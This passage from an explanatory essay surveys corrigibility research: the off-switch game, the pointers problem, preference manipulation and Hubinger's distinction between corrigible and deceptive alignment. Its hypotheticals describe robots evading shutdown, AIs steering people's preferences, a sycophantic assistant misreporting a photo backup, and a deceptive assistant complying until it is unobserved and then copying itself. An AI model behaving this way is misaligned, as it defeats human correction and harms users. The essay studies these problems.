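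With the wrong formula, the risky action looks worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is only −1.05, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

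Carey then tries several ways of adding an off switch:

1. The human can order the robot to shut down after it has started the risky action but before any harm is done. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot still thinks that carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so it ignores the order and nothing improves.
2. The programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. This is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
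3. The hard-coded robot can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the point where the human could stop it. A faulty robot takes that route, because people sometimes press buttons by mistake, and the average is negative again.
4. The programmers offer a large reward for shutting down. This stops the faulty robot, but working robots shut down too, so the human gets nothing.
5. The programmers use a form of utility indifference, in which shutting down is worth as much to the robot as it would expect from carrying on. If the robot loses slightly by going round the button, it accepts shutdown. If it gains slightly, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it goes round.

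In the last case, whether the human avoids a loss of 50 depends on whether the robot has a use for a few spare parts. Carey also considers making the robot indifferent to whether it avoids the button, but then its utilities often don't determine what it does. If it breaks ties by asking the human, it has to ask whenever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of letting it act by itself.

Carey argues that a wrong prior could cause the same failures, and that a wrong discount rate could cause related ones. Another error defeats the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model fits the orders it receives. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Whenever the human orders the good action, the robot thinks it predicted the order perfectly. It therefore passes the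 test, stops deferring and performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order.

Carey constructed these examples, choosing the 10% error rate and the loss of 50, so they don't show how often real programmers would make such mistakes. But they show that proofs about the off-switch game don't apply to a robot with these errors, because those proofs assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. Clark cites them as evidence that an agent can be incorrigible "inside the very framework built to prevent it". Carey's faulty robots ignore the human from the first move, without needing to have learned everything they can, whereas Yudkowsky's robot becomes dangerous because of what it expects to learn.

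An off switch exists mainly for when everything else has failed, so Carey thinks it shouldn't depend on programmers getting everything else right. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that has verifiable code and can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible, but leaves the design to others.

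Later researchers have looked for guarantees that don't depend on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over the robot's task. Once the owner says "shut down", the room robot would consider only options that comply, so it would never compare 100 with 60. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate utilities in order of priority. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that Nayebi's framework provably meets its own criteria for corrigibility without requiring the AI to be uncertain about people's preferences.

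Learning more about the owner would not weaken a priority of this kind. But *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* does not model decisions over time, and it acknowledges that an agent might give something up now so that it could manipulate the button later. The results that do rely on uncertainty have the same gap: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model to future work, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* does the same with the repeated version of its game. A theorem about a single decision can't settle the problem of fully updated deference, because that problem is about what an agent does over time.

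### Does the fault lie in learning or in the prior?

The researcher Ivan Vendrov argues that fully updated deference is a weak objection to building AIs that are uncertain about human goals. He assumes that the AI gives the real goal some probability, since anyone who favours the approach would agree that it must. If the AI then believes that people would be worse off if they switched it off, he argues, they have no good reason to do so unless it is mistaken, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes.

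Vendrov considers two reasons why a very capable AI might still be mistaken. Its code could contain an error, but that is a problem for almost any approach to alignment. The more serious possibility is that developers will select AIs for how effectively they act, even if this makes their beliefs less accurate. An AI that keeps track of what it doesn't know may lose out to one that acts boldly on a guess. Vendrov therefore attributes the problem to bad priors combined with competitive pressure, rather than to updating on evidence itself.

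One commenter objected that being more capable doesn't help if the AI's own rule determines what counts as a mistake. The room robot makes no reasoning error when it concludes that the owner wants a study, a nursery or a workshop. A more intelligent robot with the same prior would reach the same conclusion faster.

Vendrov thinks that a sufficiently broad prior is easy to describe, at least in the abstract. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some probability to every computer program, so it includes any goal that a program can express. But reasoning with such a prior could be intractably hard. Another commenter asked how an AI would use camera input to decide between these programs. An AI whose prior includes every possible goal can still settle on the wrong one if it has the wrong rule for interpreting behaviour. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still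 unsolved*, wrote that nobody knew a simple rule for finding a good target, even for an AI with a limited task.

Paul Christiano agreed that an AI that could learn the right values would be fine, but thought that Vendrov had assumed away the main difficulty. Many researchers are interested in corrigibility because they doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that reaches the right values, even with unlimited data. They hope that an AI that accepts correction would let them avoid needing such a procedure. Christiano thought fully updated deference shows that making the AI uncertain about human goals doesn't remove the need for one, because once the AI has used all its evidence, what it does depends on whether its learning procedure was right.

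Christiano did see two reasons for optimism. Researchers might solve the other difficulties of learning values, or the point at which an AI has learned all it can might be a long way off. But he was less excited about the extra time, because the worst outcomes are unlikely to come from real uncertainty about what people want. An AI could quickly learn, for example, that people don't want it to kill them.

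After a discussion with Russell, Christiano understood him to hope that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. On this view, the theory of human preferences would only have to be good enough at each stage that people would be happy for the AIs of that time to act on its best guess. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short period, or if AIs do much of the cognitive science themselves. Vendrov agreed that a good enough solution would give people more time, which might prove decisive if they used it to automate alignment research.

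Another commenter asked why developers would put a prior that can learn human preferences into a powerful agent before checking what it learns. They could instead train the system on evidence about people first, and inspect the result while it has no power to act. The reply was that developers should do this but still leave the AI with some uncertainty, because they probably can't teach it everything in advance.

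### A statement of the problem

CIRL may also address a different question from the one its critics ask. Christiano suggested that critics might see CIRL as a restatement of the alignment problem. It would then make more sense to compare it with other statements of the problem than with proposed solutions. The game defines what it would mean for an AI to help someone whose goals it doesn't know, but leaves designers to supply the prior and the rule for interpreting evidence. An AI that plays it doesn't have to keep an explicit list of possible goals. Vendrov agreed that CIRL restates the problem and found it useful because the restatement gives AI researchers a precise mathematical object to discuss.

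Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly support this reading. They write that CIRL "formalizes the value alignment problem", but also that it "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". The off-switch game justifies the second claim for a single decision, if the AI's model is right and the AI still has something to learn from the human. Fully updated deference and Carey's examples show how the claim can fail when these conditions don't hold.

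Nobody in this debate argues that an AI with a sufficiently wrong prior would reliably let people correct it. The participants disagree about how likely such a prior is, and about whether an off switch should still work if the AI has such a prior. Russell thinks designers can avoid ruling out the truth and get close enough to it to be useful. Yudkowsky thinks every rule people can currently state will fail, and that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody could switch off.

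This disagreement matters more when a mistaken AI can do more damage. Suppose designers are 90% sure that the real goal is on the room robot's list. A robot that resists shutdown is worth 90 on average. A robot they can stop when they see it is wrong is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, only slightly more. But if the wrong plan were worth −10,000 instead of 0, as it might be for an AI far more powerful than a household robot, the robot that resists would be worth −910 and the one they can stop would still be worth 96.

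## What makes human goals hard to refer to?

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone can state a good enough rule for finding out what a person wants. The example of the owner who wanted their late mother's room restored shows why such a rule is hard to write, even before anyone trains an AI to follow it. The owner wants the room as it really was, including the corners that no photograph shows. They may misremember it, and the robot could make them content with a poor copy by changing what they remember. If the robot sees the owner throw out an old lamp, it must also work out whether the owner disliked the lamp or made a mistake.

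### Things people value but never see

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person would much prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The person ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

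Suppose the person gives each world a score out of 100:

| World | Score from the pictures | What it is worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly rich, no genocide | 80 | 80 |
| Richer, with a genocide in the news | 10 | 10 |
| Richer, with a genocide nobody reports | 90 | 10 |

An AI that maximises the score picks the third world. If it started in the second, it could shut down the newspapers and raise the score by 80 without saving anyone.

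The score is the person's estimate of how well things are going, but they care about how things are actually going, and most of that is hidden from them. Wentworth puts this in terms of latent variables, which are the things in someone's picture of the world that they infer instead of sensing directly. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent variables, because the eye receives only light. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar problem in which some plans lead to a future that looks great on camera but is catastrophically bad. The model that predicted the camera images may contain the information that someone has tampered with the cameras, but the images don't show it.

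Wentworth thinks that having people rank the AI's actions, instead of pictures of the results, would solve this problem if they had accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. But real people can't foresee most of what a complicated plan will do, and some plans involve things they have no concept of. A medieval farmer, for example, couldn't usefully rank two proposals for genetic engineering.

Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't always help either. Suppose someone pays a company to engrave their name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. If an engineer removes the plaque just before launch, the customer would mind, even though they will never find out.

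Nor can an AI learn about such preferences by watching what people do. Let u be a person's utility function, which may depend on things they never observe. Averaging over those hidden things gives a second function,

u′(o, a) = E[u | o, a]

which depends only on what the person observes, o, and what they do, a. Someone who maximises u′ makes exactly the same choices as someone who maximises u. An AI that sees only the choices can't tell whether a person wants distant strangers to be happy or just acts on the evidence that they are. If nothing the person does affects those strangers, the choices reveal nothing about them at all.

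### Concepts that match nothing

The AI might therefore aim to achieve what the person wants in reality, whatever the person believes. But the person may care about something that doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what an AI should do for this person.

If the person only lights a candle for the ghosts now and then, the AI can perhaps let the matter drop. Abram Demski makes the case harder. Suppose someone justifies nearly everything they value, such as honesty and hard work, by saying that it pleases the ghosts of their ancestors. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might

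- give up the values that they justified in this way;
- keep all the same values without the justification;
- keep them all, and treat "pleasing the ancestors" as a figure of speech;
- keep most of them, but revise those that ancestor worship had distorted.

These lead to very different lives, and an AI can't work out which is right just from knowing that there are no ghosts. It might predict which one the person would choose, but people in such a crisis may not trust their own first reaction. Demski therefore thinks designers shouldn't impose a general method of translation. The AI should learn how people think such changes ought to be handled, and handle them in a way those people would endorse.

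One reply is that most people have many separate values, few of which depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will normally go on protecting their children. This makes the example less alarming, but the worry extends to ordinary concepts. An AI might predict the world very well using concepts quite unlike "table" or "happiness". According to Wentworth, its predictions will be poor if it uses the person's picture of the world instead, but the things the person values may not appear in its own picture.

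Researchers have tried to build a bridge between the two pictures. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one and wants to keep its utility function. The method looks for a function φ that turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, and then values a new state s at

U(φ(s))

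It chooses φ to make the two models' predictions as similar as possible. But a best φ always exists, even when it is a poor match. For the person who believes in ghosts, φ might match "happy ghosts" with quiet nights in the attic, and the AI would then insulate the roof to keep out noise.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the condition under which a translation is certain to exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can observe, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each person's variable must account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice wants to be sure that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine her variable.

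For example, suppose the two observations are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and Alice's variable is that temperature. She can find it from either part, and once she knows it, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other. Any variable Bob uses to explain what the two parts have in common must therefore contain the temperature. Alice must be able to find her variable from either part alone because Bob could use the complete state of one part as his variable, and hers must be calculable from that too. The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

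This is encouraging for concepts like "tree", since many separate observations point to the same thing. But some sets of observations have no such variable. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions, and a person who believes in ghosts may expect footsteps in the attic when an AI expects none. The guarantee then covers only the part of the world where their predictions agree.

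### Making the person easier to satisfy

Having an AI judge plans with its present evaluator solves only the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, the evaluator is a person, and the AI can change that person. For example, it could make them easier to please by making them want very little.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which an AI's actions can change a person's preferences as well as the world. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who starts out sceptical. The first round is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each further round is then worth 100 to him. If the AI does nothing, Bob stays sceptical, or becomes sceptical again if he was a believer.

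Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. What the AI does depends on which of Bob's preferences it aims to satisfy.

- If it counts whatever Bob wants at each moment, three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him.
- If it counts what Bob wants at the end, it converts him even if there is only one round, because the believer looks back and approves.
- If it counts what Bob wants at the start, it leaves him alone.

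An AI whose goal points to what the person wants now can keep those wants from changing, even though this goal looks like the safe choice. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI starts, it will keep feeding them to him, and if he loses interest by chance, it will win him back.

Lock-in is also a problem for the off switch. Demski points out that an AI serving the person who first turned it on might manipulate that person's later self, or stop them from shutting it down, because the earlier self would have wanted it to keep running. The AI could instead serve the person as they are at each moment. Its goal would then keep changing, and agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their goals. Demski argues in defence that such an AI would be no less consistent over time than the person it serves.

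Even an AI that counts only a person's current preferences can have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him to become one, and he then hates it. Because the AI still counts only his original ambition, it keeps encouraging him, although he now values each further round of encouragement at −10.

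Demski suggests that the AI's goal should follow changes in what the person wants, but that the AI should gain nothing by causing those changes. The AI would predict each plan's effects on the world in the normal way. It would separately estimate what the person wants, ignoring any effect the plan would have on the answer. On this view, a stable pointer looks a lot like indifference to one's own influence on what the person wants, which resembles both utility indifference, the method tried on the shutdown problem, and Armstrong's "indifferent" agent.

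Carroll and colleagues test a similar rule, which judges each round by the preferences Bob would have had if the AI had done nothing. A sceptical Bob would have stayed sceptical, so every round of conspiracy theories counts as −100 and the AI shows him none. If Bob would have changed his mind anyway, the AI goes along with the change. But the AI gets no credit for improving what someone wants, which is much of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. The rule also doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

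An AI that ignores its real effects on people can also make strange plans. In one of Demski's examples, an AI must not manipulate Sally, so it plans as though nothing it says could change her mind. Ben hears the same words and is just as easy to persuade. The AI expects its words to change only Ben's mind, so its plan may rely on a disagreement that never happens. In an extreme case, people adopt whatever values the AI suggests. If the AI ignores this influence, it will serve a blend of all the values it might have suggested, each weighted by how likely it was to suggest them.

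It may be unclear what someone would want if nobody influenced them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often form preferences on the spot. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. An AI that asks which of two holidays someone prefers may therefore create the preference it is trying to measure. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of looking for a fixed target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI tied closely to people's past preferences will suit them less and less as social norms change.

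Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious target lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose preferences are changing, and usually do it acceptably without a theory of how to.

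### Preferences or mistakes?

Even if a man had fixed preferences about things that exist, and the AI knew exactly what he would do in every situation, the AI would still have to separate what he wants from the mistakes he makes in pursuing it.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

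p(R) = behaviour

The planner contains all of the person's biases and bad habits. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. For example, a man eats a packet of biscuits every night and complains about it every morning. At least four explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What he wants | How he acts on it | How an AI should help |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | Perfectly | Buy more biscuits |
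| To avoid biscuits | He always does the worst thing for his own goals | Hide the biscuits |
| Nothing at all | From habit | It makes no difference |
| To be healthy, and some biscuits | Sensibly by day, with little willpower at night | Buy smaller packets |

Most people would choose the last explanation, or something like it. The AI can't reach it by watching him for longer, because it already knows everything he would do, including what he would say if asked about biscuits. The complaints are behaviour too, and each of the first three planners can account for them.

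Scientists normally deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. The first three explanations are about as simple as any can be, because a program can construct them directly from the behaviour. The fourth probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each weakness is and when it applies. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and any such measure depends partly on the choice of programming language.

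They do prove that we can't use simplicity to tell an explanation from its opposite. If we reverse everything the man wants in the fourth explanation and have him pursue the reversed wants exactly backwards, the two reversals cancel out, so his behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. An AI that settled on this version would work against everything he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong show that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever the AI does, some reward function consistent with the man's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

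People still manage to understand each other. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody can learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. An AI needs such assumptions too. The off-switch game, for example, assumes that its owner is either rational or "noisily rational" according to a known formula. Mindermann and Armstrong still hope that a few modest assumptions would let an AI learn the rest from data.

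Paul Christiano describes a similar difficulty, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano considers this wide open, even though it is easier than the real problem, in which data and computing power are limited.

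In most machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows an AI to imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour to leave out, and it can't learn this by making the model more accurate. Simple assumptions about human error have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company, and he expects describing how people fall short of their goals to be as hard as describing people completely.

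If an AI serves several people, it also needs a rule for combining what they want, and they may disagree about that rule too. They may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that one person's past and future selves can disagree much as different people do, with the added problem that an AI can influence which future self comes to exist. Researchers often leave such questions aside. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most leave values undefined and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

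### Does an AI need a precise reference?

Alex Turner thinks much of this difficulty comes from trying to write an objective that captures what people want and then get an AI to care only about that objective. Turner criticises this plan in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Suppose designers want an AI that makes diamonds, and build it to look for plans that a judge will rate highly for making diamonds. This AI cares about ratings, so it has reason to find plans that fool the judge. Even an AI that would never tamper with the judge can search for plans that the judge overrates.

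Turner would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly. On this view, training rewards shape the AI as a chisel shapes a statue, and they don't have to resemble the goal it learns. People came to care about their families without anyone giving them a perfect formula for their families' welfare. Turner adds that nobody has written an objective that a powerful AI could safely maximise, even for making diamonds or copying a single strawberry. Turner takes this as a sign that researchers are attempting the wrong task, while others take it as a sign that alignment is hard.

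When a commenter raised a similar objection to the pointers problem, Wentworth replied that trainers still have to know which values they are trying to instil, and that these must match what people want in every way that matters. Turner's approach may remove the need for a formula, but the trainers still need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. His approach also changes the case for corrigibility, because an AI that values people's welfare directly has no built-in reference to what they want. If it came to value a slightly wrong version of welfare, it would have reason to keep its owners from correcting it.

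Another reply is that AI systems already have the concepts they need. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks contain many recognisable human concepts, and that different networks largely learn the same ones. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Anyone could ask it and read the answer, so people would soon have a usable function for judging outcomes. He thought this made one part of alignment easier than researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had suggested.

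This is a strong reply to the worry that an AI would have no concept of a person's welfare, but it is weaker against the biscuit example. A language model would probably choose the fourth explanation, because it has learned from human writing what people regard as weakness of will. It therefore has the shared assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say an AI needs, including any that are wrong. A function that judges as well as an average person may also make the same mistakes as that person when judging plans that are too complex for them to follow.

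Barnett accepted that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes doesn't show that it cares about them. The researcher Richard Ngo drew the same distinction in reply to Wentworth. Ngo imagined talking to an alien about human happiness until both sides agreed on exactly what it is, and pointed out that the alien might still not care about it. He called this the "motivation problem" and wanted to keep it separate from the problem of finding the right concept.

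Wentworth agreed that an AI could have the right concept, but thought the two problems were harder to separate. Designers still need a way to pick out that concept from everything else the AI represents in order to make it the AI's goal. Suppose they train an AI to maximise how often its user presses a button, and the user promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI may fully understand what the user has in mind, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid harmful side effects that the user is unlikely to notice before pressing the button.

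## What separates robust from non-robust corrigible alignment?

Trainers who reward an AI for every press of a button can't be sure it will end up wanting button presses. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the behaviour scores well. It doesn't write a goal into the model, and several goals could lead to the same scores. An AI might come out of training with a goal that points to what people want, one that points to something similar, or one that has nothing to do with people.

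*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. The base objective is the measure by which training selects or adjusts a model. A trained model may itself search for plans that score well on an objective of its own, which can differ from the base objective. In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may be heading for doors or for red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it enters a maze with a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call a model robustly aligned if its own objective also agrees with the base objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data.

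### Three ways to serve the base objective

Suppose a company trains an assistant to do what its users want. If the training is long and varied enough, the assistant has to learn a lot about what users want in order to score well. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

1. Training adjusts the assistant's own objective until it matches the base objective. Its parameters then contain a description of everything users want, such as honest answers and undamaged files, and it values those things directly. This is internal alignment.
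2. The assistant learns what users want as part of its picture of the world, and training changes its objective to point to that part. It values whatever users turn out to want. This is corrigible alignment.
3. The assistant learns what users want as part of its picture of the world, but its objective remains something else, such as having as many copies of itself running as possible. It does what users want because training would otherwise change it. This is deceptive alignment.

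In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger borrowed a comparison from the researcher Buck Shlegeris. Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal all follow the Bible. Jesus already wants what God wants. Luther wants to do what the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Pascal would rather do mathematics but is afraid of going to hell. Someone who saw only how well they followed the Bible couldn't tell them apart.

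An AI can get more of what it wants by pretending to share its trainers' goal. In a small example, a robot wants to reach corner B of a grid, but its training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will run five times, and the trainers can change it only after the first run and after the second. If it goes to B on the first run, they will make it want A instead, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three.

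Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model will behave like this only if it meets three conditions. Its objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, it must know that training is selecting for the base objective, and it must expect the threat of being changed to eventually go away.

### When the pointer picks out the wrong thing

The 2019 paper treated corrigible alignment as a kind of robust alignment. Hubinger soon revised this in *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, which uses the term for any model that has some sort of pointer to the base objective. The alignment is called corrigible robust alignment if the pointer is robust, and corrigible pseudo-alignment, or non-robust corrigible alignment, if it points to a stand-in that matched the base objective only in training.

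For example, Nora asks the assistant to back up 40,000 photos before she wipes her old laptop. The assistant can copy the original files, which takes all night, or small previews, which takes ten minutes. Both folders look the same until someone opens a photo at full size. The full copy is worth 10 to Nora and the previews are worth 1. But if she judged only by what she saw, she would give the full copy 7 out of 10. She would give the previews 9 if she didn't open any photos, and 0 if she did.

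Suppose one version of the assistant has a pointer to what users would approve of when they see the result. The trainers opened every file, so this approval assistant expected 7 for copying the originals and 0 for copying previews. It copied the originals, as the other versions would have. But Nora will only glance at the folder, so the approval assistant now makes previews, and she loses her photos when she wipes the laptop.

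An assistant with an internalised goal or a robust pointer still copies the originals. A deceptive assistant also copies them as long as it thinks the company might catch and retrain it. Once it is confident that nobody can catch or retrain it, it might fill Nora's storage with copies of itself.

| Type of alignment | What the assistant wants | Where its knowledge of the target comes from | How it treats correction | What happens as it learns more |
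|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The things users want, for their own sake | Training built it into the objective | Has reason to resist changes to its goal | It gets better at achieving the same goal |
| Corrigible, robust | Whatever users want | Its picture of users, which it keeps updating | As evidence about what users want | It serves users better |
| Corrigible, non-robust | Whatever users would approve on seeing the result | Its picture of users, which it keeps updating | As evidence about what users would approve | It gets better at winning approval |
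| Deceptive | Something else, such as more copies of itself | Its picture of users and of its own training | Complies while refusing could get it changed | It gets better at passing training and at knowing when it can stop |

The approval assistant wanted approval during training and still does, so it isn't pretending to have a different goal. It may mislead Nora anyway, because if she asks whether the backup is complete, "yes" is the answer she would like best. Hubinger's talk uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must choose someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want the child to be pleased; and schemers, who want the company for themselves. The approval assistant is a sycophant. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, similarly compares an engineer who simply likes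 good performance reviews with one who wants them because they lead to a raise. Either might make their work look better than it is.

A sycophant could still become a schemer. Hubinger points out that a misaligned model may be honest only because it hasn't yet worked out that deception would help it. If the approval assistant cares about long-run approval and reads that the company plans to retrain it, it has a reason to copy originals until the danger has passed. This could happen after the company has released it, so training away earlier deception isn't enough. One reader replied that people will keep monitoring AI systems after release, and that a system new to deception would probably be bad at it or try it first when little was at stake.

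Whether a pointer counts as robust depends on the base objective. The photo example assumes that the company's scoring measured what users wanted. If the company had scored the assistant only by users' ratings, a pointer to approval would match the base objective exactly. The assistant would then count as corrigibly robustly aligned, even though Nora would still lose her photos. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this by describing such a model as corrigible with respect to the base objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions". They use "inner alignment" for the match between the model's objective and the base objective, and "outer alignment" for the match between the base objective and the programmers' intentions.

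The difference between internal alignment and a robust pointer is less clear. One reader of Hubinger's post found the phrase "point to" vague, and imagined a model stored as 10 billion bits in which flipping a particular 100 would make it pursue a completely different goal just as capably. It isn't obvious whether those 100 bits are a pointer or part of an internalised goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about models that only make predictions, treats the two cases as one for most purposes. The two kinds of model can still behave differently if people's wants change. A model with an internalised goal, like the tea-making assistant that had copied a person's goal, would adapt only if its built-in description of what users want already covered the change.

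### Learning more about the wrong target

The approval assistant can stop doing what Nora wants as it gets to know her better. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she will open a photo at full size. Making previews is then worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is less than 7, so it copies the originals, as Nora wants. After watching her for a month, it learns that the chance is only 10%. Making previews is now worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it makes previews instead.

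If Nora finds out and complains, the assistant might conclude that she checks more often than it thought, or that it should have made the previews slightly larger. The complaint gives it no reason to stop aiming for approval. An assistant with a robust pointer would treat the complaint as evidence that she wants the originals, and would copy them next time even if she was unlikely to check.

Hubinger explains this with a duckling that isn't born knowing what its mother looks like and instead follows the first thing it sees. If that is a person, the duckling will keep following the person even after it learns which bird is its mother. A deceptive duckling would do better in training because it uses everything it knows about the trainers' wishes to avoid being changed, so it would follow its real mother as soon as it discovered that the trainers wanted this.

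### How exact does the pointer have to be?

Hubinger calls pointing to the base objective "a very unstable operation", because a pointer that is even slightly wrong produces pseudo-alignment. This is nearly true by definition, since any proxy that differs from the base objective in some cases is non-robust. How much harm the mismatch does depends on which cases those are and what the AI does in them.

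A model's goal could point to any of several closely related things. In the talk, Hubinger suggests that a model might learn to do whatever is stored on a certain computer, whatever the human in a particular chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. These pointers all lead to the same instructions if Bob always sits in that chair and types his instructions into that computer, but they diverge once someone else sits there.

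Training gets worse at correcting a pointer as the pointer improves. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment* (2020) explains this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training neural networks, which improves a model's score through many small changes. Suppose trainers want a model to protect swans, but its pointer picks out only white swans. The error doesn't lower the model's score until a black swan turns up, so training can't correct it before then. Similarly, if seeking approval and doing what users want require different actions in only one of 1,000 training tasks, the other 999 don't move the assistant from one goal to the other.

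A rough pointer can be worse than no pointer. A model that is learning not to crash a car might begin with the simple rule of avoiding sudden changes in speed. If its idea of a crash is still poor, pointing to that idea may work less well than following the rule, and training would then not push the model to start developing the pointer.

Small errors also matter more as an AI considers more plans, since a wider search is more likely to find a plan that looks better than it is.

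Trainers can counter this by looking for situations in which the stand-in and the real target differ. If a fruit-picking robot has learned to take round red things off trees, they can train it on trees hung with red ornaments. For the photo assistant, they could invent jobs in which a poor result looks excellent, and inspect the results more carefully than any user would. This should weaken a non-robust pointer, but only if the trainers can think of the right jobs and recognise a poor result themselves.

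In November 2019, the researcher Steven Byrnes considered how to build a robust pointer deliberately. The AI first needs a good model of a person, including their moods, beliefs and goals. Its own goal could then be some function of that model, such as whether the person achieves their goals, or be based on a prediction of what the person would say in a hypothetical situation. He considered training the whole system on examples that people had worked out by hand, or training only the model of the person and having programmers write the last step.

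Another option was to give the AI a built-in template of a human being to match against what it sees. If the template matches teddy bears, the AI will sacrifice some human welfare for theirs, and if it fails to match some people, the AI will ignore their welfare. Byrnes also noted that goal preservation may lead a system to lock in the first goal that fits its training, which would help if the right pointer came first. He concluded that he didn't know how to implement corrigible robust alignment.

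### Which goal would training favour?

Hubinger and colleagues gave five arguments about which goal a model would have after extensive training. The arguments mostly compare pointing to human goals with deception, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

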